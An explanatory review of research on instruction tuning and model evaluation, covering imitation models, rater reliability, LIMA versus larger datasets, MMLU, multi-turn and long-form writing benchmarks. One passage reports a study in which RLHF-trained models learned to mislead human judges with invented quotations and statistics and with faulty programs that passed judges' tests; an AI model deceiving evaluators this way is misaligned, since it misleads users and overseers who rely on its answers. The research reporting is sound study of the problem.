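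Wang et al. conclude that imitation can improve models significantly if the data cover a wide range of skills. This is compatible with the results on Natural Questions, because adding data tends to raise a benchmark score when the data resemble the benchmark, in subject or just in the form of the answer, and can lower it when they don't. But when Jha et al. trained models on a few thousand examples chosen to resemble their benchmarks, the models did poorly with GPT-4 as the judge.

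### Why raters miss factual errors

Gudibande and colleagues argue that crowd workers overlooked errors because the answers were fluent and confident. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they did not count how many of the preferred answers were wrong, and the benchmarks covered different tasks from the 255 prompts. For instance, they removed coding prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, so a weakness in coding could not have affected the ratings.

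Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested raters more directly. One group of crowd workers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they liked. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A different group checked the same texts for ten types of error. The researchers fitted a regression to estimate how much each type lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, much more than factual errors or misrepresenting the prompt's content did.

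In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either cautiously or assertively. Crowd workers, who were told to use Wikipedia or Google, checked the answers for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The workers found errors in 2.2% of assertive answers and 7.1% of cautious ones, while the researchers found them in 24.6% of assertive answers and 12.5% of cautious ones. With no instruction about tone, the workers found errors in 4.3% of answers and the researchers in 20.3%.

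The researchers rated 300 answers across five styles, so each of their percentages is based on perhaps a dozen errors or fewer, which is too few to show that assertive answers really contained more errors than ordinary ones. The gap between the workers' ratings and the researchers' is much larger than this uncertainty, though the researchers knew what they were looking for and admit that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased.

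A check on the workers' attention suggests another reason for the mistakes. Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer to a different prompt. The workers reported more factual errors in these answers, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Their general impression of an answer seems to have affected how they judged its details, which would also favour confident, tidy answers.

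Training a model to win approval can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied RLHF to two 7-billion-parameter models after supervised fine-tuning. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The reward came from a model of human judgements or, for programs, from passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people made in a pilot study.

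The researchers then had people judge answers to 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. The judges earned more money for correct judgements. The last two columns of the table give the share of wrong answers that they accepted as correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
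|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In one case, the trained model backed a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of statistics, and the judge who accepted the answer gave the statistics as the reason. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote for them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy rose, and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

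The reading task was a harsh test of human judgement. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read properly in three minutes, so judges had to rely on the model's argument. Even before RLHF, they were wrong on about 40% of questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Raters with more time, or with questions they can look up, might do considerably better. Fine-tuning on a small dataset also doesn't optimise for approval as RLHF does. Zhou and colleagues chose among saved copies of LIMA by reading their responses, but this applies only a weak version of the same pressure.

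The error rates in both studies come from models of 2023 and 2024. Current models get many more facts right, so raters have fewer errors to miss, but the remaining errors may well be harder to spot.

### What answer keys leave out

Preference ratings still have some value, because raters notice many things that matter to users. In the attention check by Hosking and colleagues, workers gave the swapped answer the lower score more than 97% of the time, so they could reliably tell whether an answer addressed the request. They also agreed very closely on whether a model had refused, and less closely on whether its facts were right. Six of the ten types of error lowered the overall score, and the other four were too rare for the regression to estimate their effects reliably.

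A model can score well on a benchmark but lose most preference comparisons. Of the twelve datasets that Wang and colleagues tried, Flan V2, a collection of older language tasks with very short answers, produced the highest MMLU score, 50.6%. On AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended requests, the same model won only 3.2% of comparisons with DaVinci003, while the model tuned on ShareGPT won 70.5% despite a slightly lower MMLU score of 49.3%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, with no separate count of ties. Its bias toward long answers probably doesn't explain all of a gap that wide.

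The imitation models had improved in a similar way. Untuned LLaMA often failed to follow instructions, while the imitations stayed on task and produced less toxic text. Benchmarks with solved examples in the prompt could hardly measure the improvement in following instructions, but it matters to ordinary users, who don't write five solved examples before asking a question. Gudibande and colleagues gave these gains more weight in the conference version. They had called imitation "a false promise" in the abstract of the first version, but in the later abstract they accept that it can be useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic answers.

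Raters may also judge better when asked a different question. Wang and colleagues asked 18 researchers and students whether each answer was acceptable on its own, meaning that it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. By this standard, a 65B model tuned on human-written data beat a 7B model tuned on a mixture that included ChatGPT's answers. GPT-4 had ranked the 7B model higher, with a win rate against DaVinci003 of 48.6%, compared with 43.4% for the 65B model. Both the question and the judge changed, so the comparison can't show which caused the reversal. But Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect with human raters alone. When workers checked an answer for specific errors before scoring it, their overall scores tracked almost every type of error more closely.

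## Llama and MPT models scored by both methods

Two 2023 studies evaluated the same models with both preference tests and capability benchmarks. Jha et al. trained different base models from LIMA's on its 1,000 examples and ran the capability benchmarks that the LIMA paper lacked. Wang et al. used much larger datasets.

### Short answers and long ones

Jha et al. fine-tuned two MosaicML base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, which have 7 and 30 billion parameters, on LIMA's single-turn examples and on MosaicML's own instruction data. For the 7B model, they used Instruct-v1, which has 59,300 examples, most of them opening exchanges from crowd workers' conversations with Anthropic's models. For the 30B model, they used Instruct-v3, whose 56,200 examples include part of Instruct-v1, about 10,000 worked mathematics problems, and many questions about long passages. The questions about long passages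 are 19% of the examples but, with their passages, make up 75% of the tokens.

The responses in the two kinds of data are very different. One Instruct prompt asks which of two instruments, the hyoshigi and the ronroco, is a string instrument and which is percussion, and the response is six words long. One LIMA prompt asks whether to patent an algorithm without the money to defend the patent, and the response covers deterrence, licensing, litigation funding and resale. MosaicML also assembled its datasets with benchmark scores in mind, while LIMA was meant to produce a helpful assistant.

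### A score corrected for guessing

The benchmarks came from MosaicML's Eval Gauntlet, a collection of 34 tests in five categories: world knowledge, commonsense reasoning, language understanding, symbolic problem solving and reading comprehension. On the multiple-choice tests, a script attaches each option to the question and picks the one to which the model assigns the highest probability per token, so the model doesn't write an answer. On open questions, the model's output has to begin with the correct answer.

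Guessing scores 25% on a four-option test and 50% on a two-option test, so a plain average of accuracies would mix different scales. The Gauntlet therefore converts each accuracy a into

s = (a − c)/(1 − c),

where c is the accuracy of guessing. A model that gets 30% on a test where chance gives 25% scores (0.30 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.067. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines results from many benchmarks, makes the same correction.

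The correction also magnifies the effect of luck, because it doubles every difference on a two-option test and some of the Gauntlet's tests are very small. COPA, one of six commonsense tests, has 100 two-option questions. If the six tests count equally, eight more correct answers on COPA would raise the category score by almost 0.03, which is as large as many of the differences between the tuned models.

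### The reversal

For the preference evaluation, GPT-4 compared the models' responses to LIMA's 300 test prompts. Jha et al. sampled three responses per prompt from each model and averaged the results. They excluded ties, which occurred on at most five of the 300 prompts. The last column of the table gives each model's win rate against the model of the same size tuned on LIMA's examples.

| Base model and training data | Gauntlet average | Win rate against the LIMA-tuned model |
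|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B, untuned | 0.333 | – |
| MPT-7B, LIMA (1,000) | 0.341 | – |
| MPT-7B, Instruct-v1 (59,300) | 0.360 | 45.3% |
| MPT-7B, random 5,000 from Instruct-v1 | 0.356 | 40.9% |
| MPT-7B, the same 5,000 plus LIMA | 0.349 | 65.1% |
| MPT-30B, untuned | 0.429 | – |
| MPT-30B, LIMA (1,000) | 0.439 | – |
| MPT-30B, Instruct-v3 (56,200) | 0.461 | 39.3% |
| MPT-30B, random 1,000 from Instruct-v3 | 0.466 | 20.5% |
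| MPT-30B, the same 1,000 plus LIMA | 0.452 | 46.7% |

At both sizes, the models tuned on Instruct data scored higher on the benchmarks, but GPT-4 chose the LIMA-tuned models more often. The contrast is sharpest between the two 30B models trained on 1,000 examples each. GPT-4 chose the LIMA-tuned model 79.5% of the time, although that model scored 0.027 lower on the benchmarks. The number of examples can't explain this, since it was the same for both.

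At 30B, the benchmark advantage of tuning on all of Instruct-v3 rather than LIMA came entirely from reading comprehension, the skill that takes up three quarters of Instruct-v3's tokens. The Instruct-v3-tuned model scored 0.602 in that category, while the LIMA-tuned model scored 0.456, slightly below the untuned model's 0.484. Over the other four categories, the LIMA-tuned model was a little ahead, averaging 0.435 to 0.426. At 7B, reading comprehension accounts for about two thirds of the gap.

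Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Jha et al. trained each model only once, because repeating the runs would have cost too much. The untuned MPT-7B scored 0.333 in one set of their results and 0.324 in another, so LIMA's gain of 0.008 at that size could easily be noise.

GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA-tuned models to those tuned on Instruct data alone when Jha et al. repeated the comparison with 300 prompts from Instruct-v3's test set instead of LIMA's. At 30B, it even preferred LIMA alone to the mixture, 66.9% of the time. LIMA's success with GPT-4 therefore depended on the kind of answer it trained the models to write, rather than on test prompts from the same dataset. Those answers tended to be longer and have more bullet points. Jha et al. acknowledge that GPT-4 may have favoured length, which they didn't measure. Scoring the same answers against Instruct-v3's reference answers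 would have shown how often GPT-4 preferred a wrong one.

### Benchmarks that level off

On the Gauntlet, the 7B model scored about as well when fine-tuned on 5,000 random examples as on all 59,300, and the 30B model scored as well with 1,000 as with all 56,200. The pattern held when the researchers swapped the two Instruct datasets between the model sizes. These results complicate the idea that preference scores level off early while benchmark scores need a lot of data. Jha et al. conclude that the mix of tasks in the training data mattered more than the number of examples.

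*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) supports this on a larger scale. The team trained 1,070 models from twelve base models of roughly 7 billion parameters. For three of the base models, they compared 1,000 training examples with 20,000 from the same datasets and found no consistent gain in accuracy from the larger number. Their benchmarks included GSM8K and HumanEval, which require the model to write out a solution. The work from 2024 found no such plateau, so this result isn't a general rule.

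The Gauntlet was also poorly suited to detecting some gains. Nearly 18% of Instruct-v3's examples are worked mathematics problems, yet tuning on the full dataset raised the symbolic category score only from 0.231 to 0.236. Almost every test in that category either compares the probabilities of fixed options or requires an immediate answer, so a model that had learned to solve problems line by line could not do so. The plateau on these tests is real, but it is weak evidence about whether more data would have improved written reasoning.

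The mixtures did reasonably well on both kinds of test, as Jha et al. had hoped. At 30B, a mixture of 1,000 examples each from LIMA and Instruct-v3 closed a bit more than half of the benchmark gap between LIMA alone and the full Instruct-v3. Its win rate against LIMA alone was 46.7%, which is too close to 50% to count as a loss with 300 prompts.

The 7B mixture's win rate of 65.1% is harder to interpret. Jha et al. trained each model for ten passes through its data and kept the saved copy with the best Gauntlet score. That copy had received about 83 weight updates for the LIMA-tuned 7B model and 500 for the mixture. The learning rate was still warming up during the first 50. The mixture's better answers may be due as much to longer training as to the added examples. Choosing copies by benchmark score, rather than by reading responses as Zhou et al. did, may also have made LIMA's data look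 worse on preference than it was.

### Twelve datasets and no overall winner

Wang and colleagues looked more broadly at how the style of the data affects each test, using twelve datasets of 15,000 to 210,000 examples each. Some datasets came from older language tasks with very short answers, some from volunteers or paid writers, and others from OpenAI's models.

With LLaMA 13B as the base model, no dataset was best on all six main tests. Flan V2 was best on MMLU and ShareGPT on AlpacaEval. SuperNI, a collection of language tasks with answers of about 39 tokens, was best on questions in eleven languages. A mixture of seven datasets, with about 490,000 examples, had the best average but was best on only two of the tests.

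SuperNI also shows how far a mismatch of style can lower a score. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, untuned LLaMA 7B scored 32.2% when it answered directly and 33.0% when the prompt showed it how to reason first. After tuning on SuperNI, it scored 37.4% when it answered directly but 3.3% with the reasoning prompt. The two tests differed only in the kind of answer the prompt called for, so whether tuning appeared to improve the model or wreck it depended on which prompt was used.

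Preference scores closely followed the length of the training responses. In three of the datasets, responses averaged more than 100 tokens, and models tuned on these won between 58% and 71% of comparisons with DaVinci003 on AlpacaEval. Responses in the other nine datasets were shorter, and no model tuned on them won more than 22%. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and ties were not counted separately.

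Across the 13B models, win rate correlated even more strongly (0.96) with the average number of unique tokens per answer. Wang and colleagues then built a dummy judge that always chose the answer with more unique tokens. It generally gave models higher win rates than GPT-4 did, but its win rates explained 91% of the variation in GPT-4's.

GPT-4 may have preferred longer responses partly because they were better. Better writers may well give fuller answers, and a 39-token reply to an open-ended request is often a bad one. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca allow a cleaner comparison because they have the same prompts. DaVinci003 wrote the responses in Alpaca, which average 65 tokens, and GPT-4 wrote those in GPT4-Alpaca, which average 162.

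| LLaMA 13B tuned on | Alpaca | GPT4-Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 21.9% | 63.1% |
| MMLU, no examples in the prompt | 45.0% | 46.9% |
| GSM8K, eight examples | 9.5% | 16.5% |
| HumanEval, solved within ten attempts | 29.9% | 36.6% |
| Questions in eleven languages | 31.1 | 23.5 |

Training on new responses to the same prompts almost tripled the win rate. The benchmark gains were much smaller, and the score on other languages fell. HumanEval has 164 tasks and this test used only 200 GSM8K problems, so the gains in coding and arithmetic are about the size of the sampling error. The models were also trained to write like GPT-4, which probably raised their win rate because GPT-4 was the judge.

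Training data can match a test in several ways, and sharing its topic may not be the most important. Harada and colleagues found that mathematics data helped on mathematics tests and code data on code tests. But across their ten datasets, perplexity, a measure of how poorly the base model predicts a text, was a better guide to gains than similarity of content. Models gained more from data with lower perplexity. With only ten datasets, though, it is hard to separate the effect of perplexity from that of other differences between them. In the same tests, 1,000 examples from LIMA produced smaller gains than 1,000 from Alpaca, so LIMA's careful selection by hand gave no advantage there.

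### Can a multiple-choice test show what tuning adds?

Some results in Jha et al. support the commenter who doubted that alignment training could improve MMLU scores. With ten solved examples in the prompt, MPT-30B scored 48.3% on MMLU before tuning, 46.8% after tuning on LIMA, and 48.1% after tuning on 1,000 Instruct examples or 50.2% on all 56,200. When the prompt includes solved examples and the model has fixed options to compare, tuning has little left to improve unless the training data contain the facts needed to answer the questions.

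Small models of that time scored too close to chance on MMLU for it to measure much. The untuned MPT-7B scored 28.0%, or 0.04 after correcting for guessing. Databricks, which had acquired MosaicML, later checked the Gauntlet with five 3-billion-parameter models trained on increasing amounts of text. A useful benchmark should rank the models trained on more text higher. On MMLU, none of the five did better than guessing. Some other tests ranked the models in the wrong order, and Databricks removed the worst of these. One test of commonsense questions ranked them correctly with no examples in the prompt but tended to rank them backwards with one example.

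But MMLU scores can rise a lot after tuning, even when the prompt contains solved examples. Wang and colleagues tested LLaMA at four sizes before and after tuning on their mixture of seven datasets.

| MMLU with five examples in the prompt | Untuned | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 33.8% | 47.1% | +13.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | 46.4% | 51.9% | +5.5 |
| LLaMA 30B | 57.9% | 58.4% | +0.5 |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.3% | 60.8% | −2.5 |

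The gain shrinks as the base model gets larger, and at 65B it becomes a loss. The 7B model probably already had knowledge that it couldn't use on four-option questions, even with five examples in the prompt, and training on many short question-and-answer tasks fixed this. The 65B model probably didn't have this problem, so tuning had little to fix and slightly lowered its score. If the mixture had mainly taught new facts, the larger models should have learned some of them too. A rise on MMLU is therefore weak evidence that tuning added knowledge, and tuning may still have been useful when the score stays flat.

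When a test offers no answer options, knowledge scores can peak after very few training examples. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) fine-tuned five models on factual questions and tested them on other questions without reference text. Accuracy rose as the number of training examples increased from 60 to 240, but adding more brought no improvement and often a significant decline. This pattern would be expected if a few examples are enough to teach the form of an answer and the rest mostly interfere with recall.

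Tuning can add facts, but inefficiently, and the form of the data also matters. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after the model's training data ended. The tuned model answered only 11% of questions about those events correctly. They also trained models to write in one of ten tones, such as sarcastic or formal, using 500 to 700 chat exchanges for each model. Another model matched the answers to the right tones 96.3% of the time.

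This is weaker support than it seems for the view that tuning teaches style and not knowledge, because the tone experiment trained and tested the model on the same kind of exchange, while the other trained it on articles and tested it on questions. Zhao and colleagues separated the effects of training format and type of content in nearly 4,000 further runs. Question-and-answer pairs taught facts much better than articles did, and facts about the outside world were not significantly harder to teach than facts about a persona the model was supposed to adopt. Numbers were harder to teach than categories or emotional traits. The models also did badly when they had to use a new fact as one step in a longer chain of reasoning, even if they could state it when asked directly.

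## Separate curves for mathematics, multi-turn conversation and long answers

Whether a score levels off after a thousand or so examples may depend on the ability being tested. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, measured three abilities separately. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, 13B and 33B on 1/256, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and all of a dataset, going through the data three times:

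- For mathematics, they used 110,142 worked solutions to about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, and tested on GSM8K.
- For code, they used the 20,022 exercises in Code Alpaca, and tested on HumanEval.
- For general conversation, they used 86,060 examples from ShareGPT, and tested on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 grading each answer from 1 to 10.

| Test and base model | 1/256 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
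| GSM8K, 7B | 12.7% | 22.7% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 49.1% |
| GSM8K, 13B | 18.4% | 27.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% | 51.4% |
| GSM8K, 33B | 29.2% | 44.6% | 54.6% | 56.1% | 57.9% |
| HumanEval, 7B | 5.5% | 9.1% | 12.2% | 11.6% | 18.4% |
| HumanEval, 13B | 10.4% | 12.2% | 12.8% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
| HumanEval, 33B | 14.0% | 18.6% | 22.0% | 25.6% | 26.8% |
| MT-Bench, 7B | 4.00 | 5.11 | 5.61 | 5.85 | 5.88 |
| MT-Bench, 13B | 2.95 | 5.24 | 5.66 | 6.03 | 6.13 |
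| MT-Bench, 33B | 2.30 | 5.99 | 6.17 | 6.66 | 6.63 |

Mathematics scores rose at every step, but the gains shrank sooner for the largest model. Going from 6,883 examples to 110,142 added 13 points for the 7B model but only 3.3 for the 33B model, a gain close to the sampling error. This may be why Harada and colleagues, who mostly used newer and stronger base models, found no consistent gain between 1,000 and 20,000 examples. The later examples also mostly added other solutions to problems already covered, because the dataset has about 15 solutions per problem and a random quarter of it includes nearly every problem.

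Dong and colleagues describe the code curves as irregular at 7B and 13B but rising steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data at 33B. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, too few to support much of this contrast. The dip in the 7B curve is a single task. The 13B model solved 20, 21 and 22 tasks at the three middle data sizes, then about 30 with all the data (another table in the paper gives 17.1% for that score, or 28 tasks). Dong and colleagues attribute the irregularity to differences between Code Alpaca's exercises and HumanEval's tasks, and argue that only the largest model could carry over what the two have in common.

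The mathematics examples were in-domain data, from the same collection as the test problems, while the code and conversation examples matched their tests less closely. This difference also complicates the comparison between abilities. At every model size, 430 mathematics examples produced a higher GSM8K score than all 86,060 conversations. Mathematics scores may therefore have kept rising as data was added partly because of this close match, and not only because mathematics needs more data than conversation does.

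Another experiment suggests that chat tuning can hide a skill without removing it. Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on all the mathematics and code data, then on ShareGPT, and it scored 32.6% on GSM8K. When they mixed 430 mathematics and 78 code examples into the ShareGPT stage, it scored 41.9%, and its MT-Bench grade was no worse. A model trained on 430 mathematics examples alone had scored only 12.7%, so adding them to the ShareGPT stage probably helped the model keep using what it had learned in the first stage.

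### Is the plateau in the ability or in the grader?

MT-Bench grades rose fastest between 336 and 1,344 conversations and kept rising slowly afterwards. At 7B, the remaining data added 0.77 points, about as much as replacing the 7B model with the 33B one when both had all the data. The paper's abstract says that general ability levels off after roughly a thousand examples, which is too strong a description of the MT-Bench results.

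The early jump may be due more to the length of training than to the number of examples. The paper gives the batch size, the number of examples per weight update, as 16 in one place and 128 in another. If it was 128, the models trained on 336 conversations received only about 8 updates, and those trained on 1,344 received about 32. With 336 conversations, the 13B and 33B models scored about as badly as untuned LLaMA 13B, which scored 2.61 in tests by Zheng and colleagues. LIMA was trained for 15 passes over its data, and more passes over the same 336 conversations might have produced much of the jump.

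The slow rise after 1,344 conversations could mean that the models had stopped improving much, or that GPT-4's grades didn't reflect the improvement. GPT-4 could give higher grades, since Zheng and colleagues report 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 8.99 for GPT-4. But it was a poor judge of correctness. On ten mathematics questions, each judged twice with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. When it first wrote its own solution and used that as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

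Zheng and colleagues also found a difference between models that didn't show up in their MT-Bench grades. They tuned LLaMA 7B separately on 3,000 selected ShareGPT conversations and on the full set, which had 77 times as many tokens. The MT-Bench grades were 5.95 with the smaller set and 6.00 with the full set, but the MMLU scores were 37.3% and 47.1%, compared with 35.2% before tuning. The MT-Bench grades may still be accurate, because small LLaMA models seem to gain on MMLU largely by getting better at four-option questions, as results from Wang and colleagues suggest, and that needn't improve their answers in a chat.

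To separate the two explanations, someone could check the MT-Bench answers of the models tuned on 1,344 and 86,060 conversations for errors, using reference solutions for the mathematics and coding questions. If the larger dataset produced far fewer errors but nearly the same grades, the grader would be causing the plateau, whereas if the errors had levelled off too, the cause would be the models' ability. Planting errors in good answers and seeing whether their grades fall would test the grader directly. Either test would need more than MT-Bench's 80 questions. Dong and colleagues averaged three runs for each grade, which reduces the noise in grading but not the chance variation from the choice of questions.

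### The second turn

In MT-Bench, the second turn of a question usually builds on the first. In one question, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then has to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. In another, it has to find f(2) for f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and the answer is 0. It then has to find an x that makes f(x) equal 0, so it can use its first answer and reply 2 without solving the equation. GPT-4 grades each turn separately, and the usual score is the average of all 160 grades.

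This average can hide a large difference between turns. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested base models with URIAL, a fixed prompt containing some rules and three sample questions with answers. They compared them with the tuned versions released by the same developers, which usually had far more training than a small dataset provides.

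| Model | First turn, prompted | First turn, tuned | Second turn, prompted | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The prompted models were at most about 1.5 points behind on the first turn, but GPT-4's base model was 4 points behind on the second. One likely reason is that URIAL's examples are all single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, the second-turn grade of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the single exchanges and adding three separately labelled two-turn examples raised it from 5.31 to 6.71. The tuned version scored 7.73, so the three added examples closed more than half of the gap without changing any weights. LIMA's 30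 added dialogues had a similar effect through training. Mistral improved less, and six extra examples worked no better than three for either model.

A base model may get a high first-turn grade on MT-Bench without any sample answers in the prompt. The Mistral base model scored 6.52 this way, only about half a point less than with URIAL. This score depended on having the software always choose the most probable token after a penalty for repetition. Yet the same base model's win rate was only 2.9% on a newer version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for length, and 14.9% with ten random examples from the SkillMix dataset in the prompt. MT-Bench grades can evidently make a base model look closer to a tuned one than direct comparisons do.

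Zhao and colleagues then compared putting examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same examples. GPT-4 Turbo had written the examples, which were single exchanges from SkillMix. Prompts could hold up to about 50 examples for Mistral and 250 for Llama-3.1-8B, while the tuning sets ranged from 3 to 4,000. For Mistral, the two methods gave almost identical first-turn grades up to 50 examples, and the grades kept improving with larger tuning sets. For Llama, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompted result.

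Adding more examples to the prompt lowered the second-turn grade, eventually below that of the base model with no examples. Tuning on more examples raised it, and Mistral almost reached the level of its developer's tuned version, although none of the training examples had a second turn. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prompted model overfits to the style of the examples in its prompt. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that tuning only sets a format, because the training examples contained no multi-turn format to copy. But the base model may already have been able to hold a conversation, and tuning may simply have made it more likely to answer.

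*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that makes it easier to separate conversational skill from general ability. It uses conversations of up to eight user turns that end with a request from AlpacaEval. Because that request makes sense by itself, a judge model, GPT-4.1, can compare a model's answer in the conversation with its answer to the same request asked alone. The judge has to choose one, so a win rate of 50% means that the earlier turns made no difference overall. Even GPT-5 Chat's answers in conversation won only 40.2% of these comparisons.

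Graf and colleagues then continued training Olmo 3 7B, which had already been through large-scale supervised fine-tuning, on varying amounts of synthetic conversation.

| Added training data | Win rate against its own single-turn answers | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| 10,000 conversations, cut to one turn | 40.2% | 73.0% | 59.7% |
| 10,000 conversations, up to eight turns | 41.9% | 72.8% | 63.2% |
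| 20,000 conversations, up to eight turns | 42.7% | 75.6% | 62.7% |

Doubling the number of conversations made almost no difference to the win rate. Cutting every conversation to one turn preserved most of the gain, which agrees with the finding that training on single exchanges can improve second turns. The full conversations had a clearer advantage over the cut ones against a fixed baseline, GPT-4's answer to the last request asked alone. The win rate against that baseline rose from 10.0% to 16.9% with the cut conversations and to 20.7% with the full ones.

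Scores on both capability benchmarks fell in all three cases. The one-turn data had much the same effect, so long conversations can't be the main cause. Graf and colleagues suspect the quality of the generated answers. They instead trained on pairs of better and worse answers, which raised the multi-turn win rate from 35.0% to as much as 44.2% and left both benchmark scores nearly unchanged. Quality also matters when datasets are the same size. *ConsistentChat* (2025) compared several sets of about 10,000 dialogues and reports that Llama-3.1-8B did best in conversation after training on the most consistent set.

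### How long an answer a model can write

The length of the training answers can limit a model more than their number does. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. None wrote much more than 2,000 words, although some could read inputs of around 100,000 tokens.

To find what limits the length of a model's answers, researchers fine-tuned a base model, GLM-4-9B, on three versions of a dataset of 180,000 chat examples. They removed responses longer than 500 words from the first version, 1,000 from the second and 2,000 from the third. The resulting models could write at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The second version kept 98% of the original examples and the third kept 99.9%, so adding about 3,400 examples, less than 2% of the data, doubled the maximum length.

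Bai and colleagues then made 6,000 training examples with responses of 2,000 to 32,000 words. GPT-4o outlined each response, with a word count for every paragraph, and wrote the paragraphs in order. After training on these and the 180,000 chat examples, the model could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words. It probably could not write more because fewer than 100 of the new responses had 20,000 words or more.

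Their benchmark has 120 writing requests, each with a required length, and scores length and quality separately. For a required length l and an actual length l′, the length score is

100 × max(0, 1 − (l′/l − 1)/3) if the text is too long, and

100 × max(0, 1 − (l/l′ − 1)/2) otherwise.

A model asked for 4,000 words scores 50 for length if it writes 2,000 and 67 if it writes 8,000. GPT-4o grades quality on relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience, with instructions to ignore length.

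| Required length | Length score without the 6,000 examples | With them | Quality without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 words | 83.8 | 83.9 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| 500 to 2,000 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 25.7 | 76.0 | 71.9 | 80.2 |
| 4,000 to 20,000 | 0 | 80.3 | 71.9 | 77.3 |

The new examples made long answers much longer without making short ones worse. Quality rose by about 5 points overall, mostly through an 18-point gain in breadth and depth. Longer text covers more, so this gain may partly reflect the extra length, despite the instruction to ignore it.

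These results fit the idea that tuning brings out abilities the base model already has. GLM-4-9B was presumably pre-trained on many long documents, and 6,000 examples seem too few to teach it to write. But long examples alone weren't enough. When Bai and colleagues replaced the new examples with 6,000 long texts from pre-training data and generated a prompt for each, much as in Humpback, the length score for the longest requests stayed at 0. They attribute this to messy web text and prompts unlike those of real users.

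*LongWriter-Zero* (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B to write long texts without annotated or synthetic examples. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying texts to imitate, and the resulting model did better on long writing tasks than models trained by supervised fine-tuning. The limit that Bai and colleagues found is therefore a limit of imitation, and may not apply to other kinds of training.

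None of the *LongWriter* scores shows whether the longer texts were true. GPT-4o assigned the accuracy grade without checking the texts against a source, so a history of Rome with invented battles could score well. Bai and colleagues checked coherence by measuring how well two other models predicted the later parts of each text from the earlier ones. Prediction improved as the texts went on, which suggests the parts were connected, but repetition would also make a text easier to predict.

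A common way to check facts in a long answer is to split it into short claims and verify each one. *LongWeave* (2025), which presents a long-form benchmark designed to be verifiable, warns that automatic extraction can produce broad or trivial claims, and that judge models struggle with long texts. Counting false claims also favours cautious answers that omit most of the facts. A newer benchmark, GAMUT, tests for factual completeness instead, using the grading rules described in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026). Applying both kinds of check to GLM-4-9B with and without the 6,000 long examples would show how much of the extra length was accurate information.

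## The 2024 power law for benchmark accuracy

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) concluded that accuracy rises as a power of the number of training examples. It fitted a single type of curve to scores in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions, whereas Dong and colleagues had found curves of different shapes for different abilities a year earlier. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx did the work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data.

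"Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" interprets the hypothesis as three claims: that a model's knowledge comes entirely from pre-training, that later training is mostly about style and teaches no new capabilities, and that a few examples are enough to reach a model's best score on a task. The first claim is stronger than the LIMA paper's, which says that knowledge is learned "almost entirely" during pre-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues later attributed the third interpretation to the hypothesis's undefined terms.

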